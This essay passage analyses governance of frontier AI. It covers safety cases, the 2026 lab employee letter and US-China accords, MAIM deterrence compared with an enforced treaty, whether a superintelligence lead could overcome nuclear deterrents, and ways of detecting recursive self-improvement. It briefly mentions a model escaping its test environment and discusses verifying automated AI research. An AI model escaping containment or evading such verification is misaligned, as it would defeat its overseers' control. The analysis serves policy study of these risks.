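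Safety cases would go further. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A laboratory that had to make one before a large training run would need to show that the run was safe enough, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be sufficient. Since the model would not yet exist, the argument would have to rest on evidence from smaller models and on plans for containing the new model and testing it during training.

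A laboratory could also state beforehand what would make it pause, such as a model escaping from its test environment. The decision would then be harder to avoid when a release was due and billions of dollars were at stake. But a laboratory can rewrite conditions it set for itself, unless it has made a binding commitment to somebody else.

Competition makes all these norms harder for a laboratory to adopt alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to prisoners who would both do better by cooperating but are each tempted to betray the other. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a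 way to slow AI* reports that the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it as a request to prepare for coordination later, and thought it showed that many insiders were terrified by how fast automated research might go. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The US government did have some crude tools for slowing American companies. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government made OpenAI delay the full release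 of another model. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but did not limit training or apply to laboratories in China.

In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps: laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step is harder because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law without government permission, and the third requires China's cooperation.

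On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for all AI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still be useful if auditors publish what they find, because investors and Congress could then put pressure on a company that ignored its promises.

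### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI at trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two governments announced that they would hold a further exchange on risks and benefits by November and have a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, though the Chinese one calls the technology AI.

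An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the American government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither country had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

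The exchange due by November was to be part of a summit in Shenzhen. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But hours before he met Xi Jinping on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports.

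The main result was an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. They have also not defined a "major" operation. The understanding limits only how militaries use AI, not how capable AI can become.

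The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither that report nor AsiaOne's describes a working incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the dialogue produced either.

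Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results in September may have been close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, a ban is a long way off, and Scher and colleagues do not expect one soon either. They propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures. A working incident channel would be a reasonable first step.

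### The objection that a halt would be toothless

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. It might forbid capabilities such as hacking, but militaries want those capabilities, so rivals are unlikely to give them up together. Each side would suspect the other of secret work and would continue its own. They argue that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", and that some states would break it without the threat of force.

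The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives reason to doubt that rivals would keep an agreement to limit AI. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is a reason not to rely on promises alone, but a treaty can include inspections and penalties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. Rivals can evidently accept intrusive inspections, but an agreement may still fail if one of them later decides to break it.

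The MIRI draft treaty provides for inspections and the use of force, so it is enforceable, at least on paper. But it does not remove the military's reasons for wanting powerful AI. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to give up the military advantage once they understand the danger, and concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025. MAIM also requires governments to be frightened, since they must be willing to attack a nuclear power's datacentres. However, a government may find it easier to fear a rival's superintelligence than its own. MAIM can work if governments fear only their rivals' systems, while a treaty also needs them to accept limits on themselves.

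### How an enforced treaty differs from MAIM

The idea of attacking datacentres to prevent superintelligence is older than MAIM. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a forbidden cluster of chips in a country outside it with an airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Many readers were shocked, but two years later Hendrycks and colleagues included strikes on datacentres as a last resort in a strategy for mainstream policymakers.

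The two approaches share many methods. Under either, governments would watch one another's datacentres and respond to a forbidden project in escalating steps. The approaches might also end in the same way, because Scher and colleagues say the conditions for lifting their ban might include a cautious development project under global monitoring, much like the shared recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. MAIM would come closer still to a treaty if inspections gradually replaced spying.

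But MAIM does not need anyone's consent. A government can sabotage its rival's project while continuing its own, and it alone decides whether the rival has gone too far. Under the treaty, the United States and China would accept the same limits. Inspectors would then have the right to enter datacentres, and a member caught breaking the rules could hardly claim that it was running a normal, legitimate business. This would answer much of Rehman and colleagues' complaint that sabotage is "unilateral and coercive".

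The treaty would not answer the complaint for countries that refused to join. They would lose access to chips under rules written by two superpowers, and might face attack if they tried to build superintelligence anyway. Consent would also disappear if the United States or China left the treaty. The other would then have to decide whether to tolerate its rival's project, sabotage it or start its own, as it would under MAIM. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first.

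The treaty would also stop development much earlier than MAIM, which is meant to stop only bids for dominance. The MIRI draft forbids training on a scale that leading developers passed several years ago. If an intelligence recursion would take years and outsiders could see it begin, stopping this early would give up a great deal of useful AI for little extra safety. But if it would take only months, a government that waited for clear signs of one might act too late. It would also be sabotaging a country that already had very capable models and enough chips to try again.

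Even the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues might leave little time to react to a violation. It would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using present AI, and Scher and colleagues recognise that a country breaking it might therefore be able to build superintelligence quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

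## Would the first state with superintelligence dominate the others?

A country that broke a treaty and built superintelligence would be most dangerous if it could then dominate everyone else. The case for racing depends on this being possible, as does much of the case for sabotage. To dominate, a state would first need an intelligence recursion to put it far ahead before its rivals began their own. It would then have to find weapons that could defeat nuclear forces, and build enough of them before anyone caught up.

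### From recursion to decisive advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues write that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They think its advantage could last for years, or even indefinitely.

The Aztecs could not threaten Spain with nuclear retaliation, so the analogy assumes much of what Hendrycks and colleagues need to show. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leading state would have to destroy its rivals' nuclear missiles, shoot them down after launch, or block the order to fire.

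Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. AI might keep improving without a sudden jump, as it did between 2022 and 2025, and China might steal any model that leapt ahead. They add that even a large lead might not bring domination if rivals protected their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

### How far a six-month lead could stretch

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn the United States' roughly six-month lead over China into dominance. How long that dominance would last depends partly on what China does next.

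Suppose the leading state starts a recursion and at once begins to advance ten times as fast as before. Its rival carries on at the old pace and takes six months to reach the point where the leader started. By then the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace:

gap = speed-up × lead = 10 × 0.5 years = 5 years

If the rival now starts an equally fast recursion, the gap stays at five years of progress. But the rival will reach the leader's current level in six months. The leader would therefore have about six months to use its advantage, unless it could stop the rival's recursion or speed up its own again.

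The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. Every gap in the table is measured in progress at the pace before the recursion began, and progress returns to that pace if the recursion levels off.

| What happens | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both recursions run at ten times the old pace | 5 years | 5 years |
| Both run at twice the old pace | 1 year | 1 year |
| The rival steals the newest model at 6 months and keeps up | None | None |
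| The rival steals it but has only enough chips for half the leader's pace | None | 2.5 years |
| Each recursion levels off after 3 months | 2.75 years | 6 months |

Stealing the leader's model helps a rival most if the theft happens late and the rival has plenty of chips. If AI progress is ten times faster than before, a stolen model that is one month out of date is behind by what used to be ten months of progress. The United States has many more AI chips than China, so China could steal the model and still fall behind again. If recursive self-improvement levels off, the leader has a large advantage for a few months and then loses most of it.

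The example also assumes that the recursion reaches full speed on its first day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual acceleration. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates that once AI did all AI research, progress would take about a year and a half to become ten times faster if there were no bottlenecks. This calculation starts from an estimate that better software halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months. Each later doubling in efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

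Chan and colleagues do not apply these figures to two competing states, but a rough calculation is easy. When the rival starts its recursion, six months after the leader, the gap is only about seven months of progress at the old pace. When the leader reaches ten times the old pace, the gap is about two years. It then widens very quickly, and the equations soon give infinite progress, which Chan and colleagues say is impossible. On these figures, a recursion might eventually give the leader a decisive lead, but the lead would look fairly ordinary for most of the first year.

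However, the six-month starting gap may be too small, because Chinese laboratories would find it harder to follow an American company that did not release its best models during a recursion.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Better AI can do more research, which leads to better AI, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly how many times software quality eventually doubles when research labour doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

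They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These numbers suggest acceleration, but for two of the three areas the 90 per cent range includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years in which companies were adding chips rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware. On the other hand, the estimates could be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

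The supply of chips could also limit a recursion. Researchers test ideas in small experiments before using them in large models, and they do not know whether those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, at least half of the lead in the example.

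In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that AI improves itself fast enough if each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive. That much extra research would make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which would add roughly one more point, and the cycle could continue.

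Their estimate for recent models is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think each point is adding more than it used to, so the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16.

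The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which recent models would already pass. However, companies have also been putting more resources into research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If those extra resources caused the faster progress, the threshold would go back up. Present AI is probably below the threshold, but the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is too uncertain to rely on.

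Developers' other figures do not show that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. In a wider survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI, technical workers put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even if they were right, AI progress would speed up by less than the staff did, because research also needs chips and data.

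Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The figure for people with strong forecasting records was 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The title of a forecast by the AI Futures Project, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. Even if Clark is right, recursive improvement could be slow, because improvements could get harder even with AI doing all the research.

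AI progress might also speed up much sooner in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to speed up first in software and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly. A state whose AI advanced this way might become far better at cyberattacks without becoming much better at finding submarines.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear-armed country can usually resist a much stronger opponent. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. A large lead in AI might add little to that influence unless it threatened Russia's second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

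Submarines are particularly hard to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help an attacker find them by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes. The defending country could respond with jamming or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one could still lose many cities. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

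AI looks more useful against mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles. The United States already collects more satellite and other data than its analysts can examine, and AI could use that data to narrow the search. But an army can protect its launchers cheaply, without advanced AI, by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or making the trucks drive faster.

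A missile shield would have less than 30 minutes to tell real warheads from decoys and stop perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said that the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

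The greatest uncertainty is about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. AI might find flaws that let an attacker disable early warning or delay the order to fire while the attacker's missiles destroyed the launchers. But nuclear states keep backup systems, and an attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. Retaliation also may not depend on an order getting through. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

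An attacker would need all these methods to work at about the same time. If a rival had 400 warheads, a surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 20. Lalwani asked whether a president would trust an AI to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. A cautious president probably would not, although one who expected China to attack first might take the risk.

These arguments are persuasive about methods that people can already imagine, but they apply much less to inventions that nobody has thought of, which is where superintelligence might matter most. They also depend on the other side having time to respond. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, notes in a summary that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". A partial precedent is the period between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines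 because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. However, the Navy was never confident enough to try to destroy them all.

There is little evidence from experience. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to measure how AI affects nuclear stability, and considers only AI built for particular tasks. He expects countries that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to avoid dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces, and countries that doubt it to take more risks. The leading state could therefore frighten a rival into automating its early-warning or launch systems, even if it were far from able to disarm that rival.

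Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state with superintelligence might dominate those that also lack powerful allies, even if Russia and China could still deter it. That would be a huge change in world politics, but it would fall short of the strategic monopoly that states are supposed to win by racing or prevent by sabotaging their rivals.

### Building the weapons in time

The best argument that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that surprise attacks have been impractical mainly because the equipment was too expensive. He thinks AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford swarms of satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

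In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can defeat the shield by building more of them. The shield would win if an interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys would still favour the side with the missiles. A much richer country might win even at equal prices, but it would be expensive.

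It is also hard to get a tenfold fall in costs from Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies he examines, producing the goods and services they sell accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and the rest goes on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to make parts and production much cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this, since part of the production cost is office work and the price of many parts mostly reflects design and testing. He may be right that costs would fall but too optimistic about how much.

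Armed forces also take time to put new equipment to use. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries gain an advantage from new technology mostly by fitting it into their training and routines, which is slow. Winter-Levy says that missile defences take years to develop. A superintelligence might shorten the design work to days, but its country would still have to launch the satellites, manufacture the interceptors and train people to operate them. In the simplest version of the six-month example, the rival would have the same designs long before the leader had finished this work.

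Cyberweapons are the main exception, because they are software and a state can copy them instantly. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a modest military lead might become decisive. The leader could use a cyberattack to stop its rival's recursion and then take several years to build everything else. This seems a more plausible route to a strategic monopoly than six months of rushed weapons production. But the rival would still have its nuclear weapons during those years, and could threaten to use them if it saw a disarming attack coming.

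### What would settle the question

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining recursion would be faster progress at a company that was not adding researchers or chips. If algorithms now double in efficiency about every 4.5 months, and that doubling time kept shrinking at such a company, the fear of a decisive lead would become much more credible. If the doubling time did not shrink even with AI doing nearly all the research, a rival six months behind would probably stay close.

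Outsiders can't check this yet because they don't know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish these figures and, ideally, to randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips to see which matters more. That experiment would be expensive, so they suggest first asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

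The nuclear part of the question is harder to test because nobody can rehearse a disarming attack on a real opponent. However, a navy could try to follow all its own missile submarines for several months while their crews tried to hide. If it could track every one continuously despite jamming and decoys, there would be much less reason to trust that submarines would survive a first strike. The government would probably keep that result secret, so its rivals would have to judge its abilities by what it built. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be difficult to hide.

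## Can rivals see a forbidden project and agree what is forbidden?

Once a state had launched thousands of satellites and interceptors, its rivals would be too late to stop the AI project that designed them. They need an earlier red line, whether they enforce it by sabotage or by treaty. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at intelligence recursion, which he describes as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

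David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's treaty, examined this proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three of his seven conditions for deterrence concern the line. Doing what rivals want to prevent must require crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks the lack of such a line is MAIM's main problem.

### Advance by small steps

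A line at full automation may come too late, because a state might make a bid for dominance while people still did a little of the research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 95 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The other five days still need people, so:

speed-up = 100 ÷ 5 = 20

That is twice the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues assume for a recursion, yet nobody has crossed the line as Hendrycks words it. Real projects would gain less, since experiments take time. But a government could keep a few people on staff to approve whatever the AIs proposed, and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated. METR (2026) similarly objected, in a May review of an Anthropic risk report, that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

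Abecassis calls the wider problem "salami slicing", where an aggressor takes many small steps and none seems to justify a war. He expected AI's contribution to research to grow in similarly small steps, and Anthropic soon provided a test case.

In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. None of the work had reached AL5.

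These figures are rough. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages. Claude then examined how staff and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and that laboratories have no standard way to measure this.

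In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence than developers' own productivity figures, which had not shown that AI was doubling the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

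| Measure at Anthropic | Reading | When the public learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude led | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | 17 September |
| Research with no human involvement | None in August | 17 September |
| AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time | About 30,000 in August | 17 September |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) | 5 November |
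| Productivity gain that staff reported with the best internal model | About 12 times | 5 November |

It is hard to tell from this record when a rival should have acted. If the trigger was full automation, the rival should have done nothing, since people still supervised the work. If it was a fleet of thousands of AIs, Anthropic had passed it several times over. A rival that preferred to act earlier would have had to choose a percentage, and 26 percent is arbitrary. Waiting for 100 percent is also risky. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, but a rival that took it seriously would have about a year to prepare.

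A rival could have seen very little of this from outside. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so counting new datacentres would not have revealed it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. The acceleration was clearer in unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Chinese readers could see the 26 per cent figure by the morning of 18 September, but only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chinese intelligence may have known sooner, if security at the laboratories is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja think.

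Better access would not necessarily have settled the matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company and its invited evaluator cannot be sure whether the company has crossed its own threshold, a foreign government deciding whether to attack a datacentre will be much less sure.

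### What governments may fail to see

Jason Ross Arnold had predicted much of this trouble in his August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. He thought governments would rely too heavily on compute, chips and datacentres because they are the easiest to watch. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by it.

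DeepSeek shows that a government can misjudge how far a rival has got. It is weaker evidence that a government would miss a recursion, because DeepSeek was catching up with American models, and a recursion would need enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is better evidence for Arnold's argument, because it happened at the frontier and did not depend on training compute growing faster.

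Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage, or that it might overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 large AI projects are recursions, and that an intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of them but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. It will raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two in three will be false. Demanding stronger evidence could reduce the false alarms, but the agency would probably miss more recursions.

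Speed makes this choice harder. A government that believes it will otherwise be permanently dominated may attack without waiting for proof. Its rival may anticipate this and strike first. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks mainly because it expects the other to.

Rivals would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, because Western laboratories are less secure and a closed society is harder to spy on. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts, but this would not help with models kept for internal research.

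Spying can also make a crisis worse. An agent sent into a laboratory to check for a recursion can steal what is needed to start one, and the laboratory can't easily tell whether the agent came to check or to steal. A state might also release false information to make its progress look slower than it is. That would be a sensible precaution against sabotage, but rivals who found out would have less reason to believe anything the state told them.

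### Using threats to win inspections

Inspections would make up for some of the weaknesses of spying. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot convincingly threaten to respond to something it cannot detect, yet it would need that threat to get the inspections that let it detect anything. It could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary datacentres or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis regards that as blackmail, which states have reason to resist. He thinks nobody should trust inspections won this way without the closest scrutiny.

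States may be able to start by limiting what they can already see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which they could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They accepted inspections on the ground only 15 years later, in the 1987 missile treaty. Governments could likewise begin with large datacentres and ask for more access later, but it would be some time before they could set a limit on recursion, in which AI systems do AI research themselves.

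### How precise a red line has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics ask too much of red lines. Abecassis worries that a recursion might be too quick to stop, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Chan and colleagues' estimate, in which progress takes about a year and a half to become ten times faster, supports them. But rivals would also need time to recognise the recursion. METR spent about 11 weeks on its assessment, with the company's help. If a recursion took six months, a similar investigation would use up more than two-fifths of the time before anyone had decided what to do. So rivals might well have time to act, but they shouldn't count on having the whole period.

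Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act reasonably, even though the term is vague. Vagueness also discourages states from going right up to the line, which they could do safely if they knew exactly where it was.

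Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, so the only doubt is about the response, but rivals might not notice a recursion at all. A court hears evidence from both sides before it decides what was reasonable, but no court would judge a maiming attack beforehand. Vague lines can probably deter a cautious government from an open bid for dominance. They are much less useful against a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month, and whose own government may not be following closely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits, and agree that a line at "AGI" would be too empty to work.

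Their other reply is that governments can clarify a vague line through talks or, failing that, limited sabotage. In talks, American and Chinese officials could agree on what counts as AI "leading" a task and how to sample the tasks. But even the two countries' channel for reporting AI incidents had no publicly explained procedure in mid-November 2026, and a shared definition of autonomy would be harder to agree on than a reporting procedure. Sabotage is a poor substitute for talks because even the victim of an open attack may not understand which of its many projects provoked it.

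### Means of verification

No single technique can show that a rival has started a recursion, but several could each supply part of the evidence. Satellite and power monitoring is the most advanced. Analysts at Epoch AI estimate the capacity of large datacentres partly by counting cooling equipment in satellite images. An Nvidia H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, so a 400-megawatt site could hold about 285,000 of them. But a cluster of 1,000 would need only 1.4 megawatts, which is easy to hide among ordinary buildings.

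Electricity use may also give some idea of what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips start and stop at the same time, so demand rises and falls sharply, though operators can smooth it out with batteries. A datacentre running AI researchers would be harder to identify. Each agent works separately, as it would for a customer, so from outside the datacentre could look like one that runs chatbots.

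Records of who owns chips and where they are would help to find small clusters. The method is simple, and by late 2026 Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported American chips. Records of new sales could be fairly good within a year or two, but records of chips already sold, smuggled or made in China would be much worse. Even accurate records would not show what the chips are computing.

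Reporting built into chips might help rivals detect a forbidden training run. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that it produced the snapshots. Some chips can already prove which software they are running, but governments have no working system of this kind for checking one another's training runs. China would also have to trust chips designed in America. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed several alternatives, including separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which both sides could examine. They found the approaches promising, but noted that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies.

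These records would be useful for a treaty that limits training. They would be less useful for a limit on recursive self-improvement, because a training run produces the same snapshots whether a person or an AI designed it.

Human inspectors can ask who designed it. The nearest thing to a trial of this is METR's work at Anthropic, which was unusually thorough. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Even then, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company now plans to embed outside evaluators permanently, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They could notice a change much sooner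 than visitors could. But Anthropic invited these people in, and persuading it to admit inspectors from a rival state would be far harder.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI inspector that would report only a verdict, an idea with a nuclear precedent. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from dismantled weapons behind an "information barrier". Inspectors would see a green or red light but not the secret measurements. Engineers built prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into use, partly because each had to trust equipment that the others might have altered.

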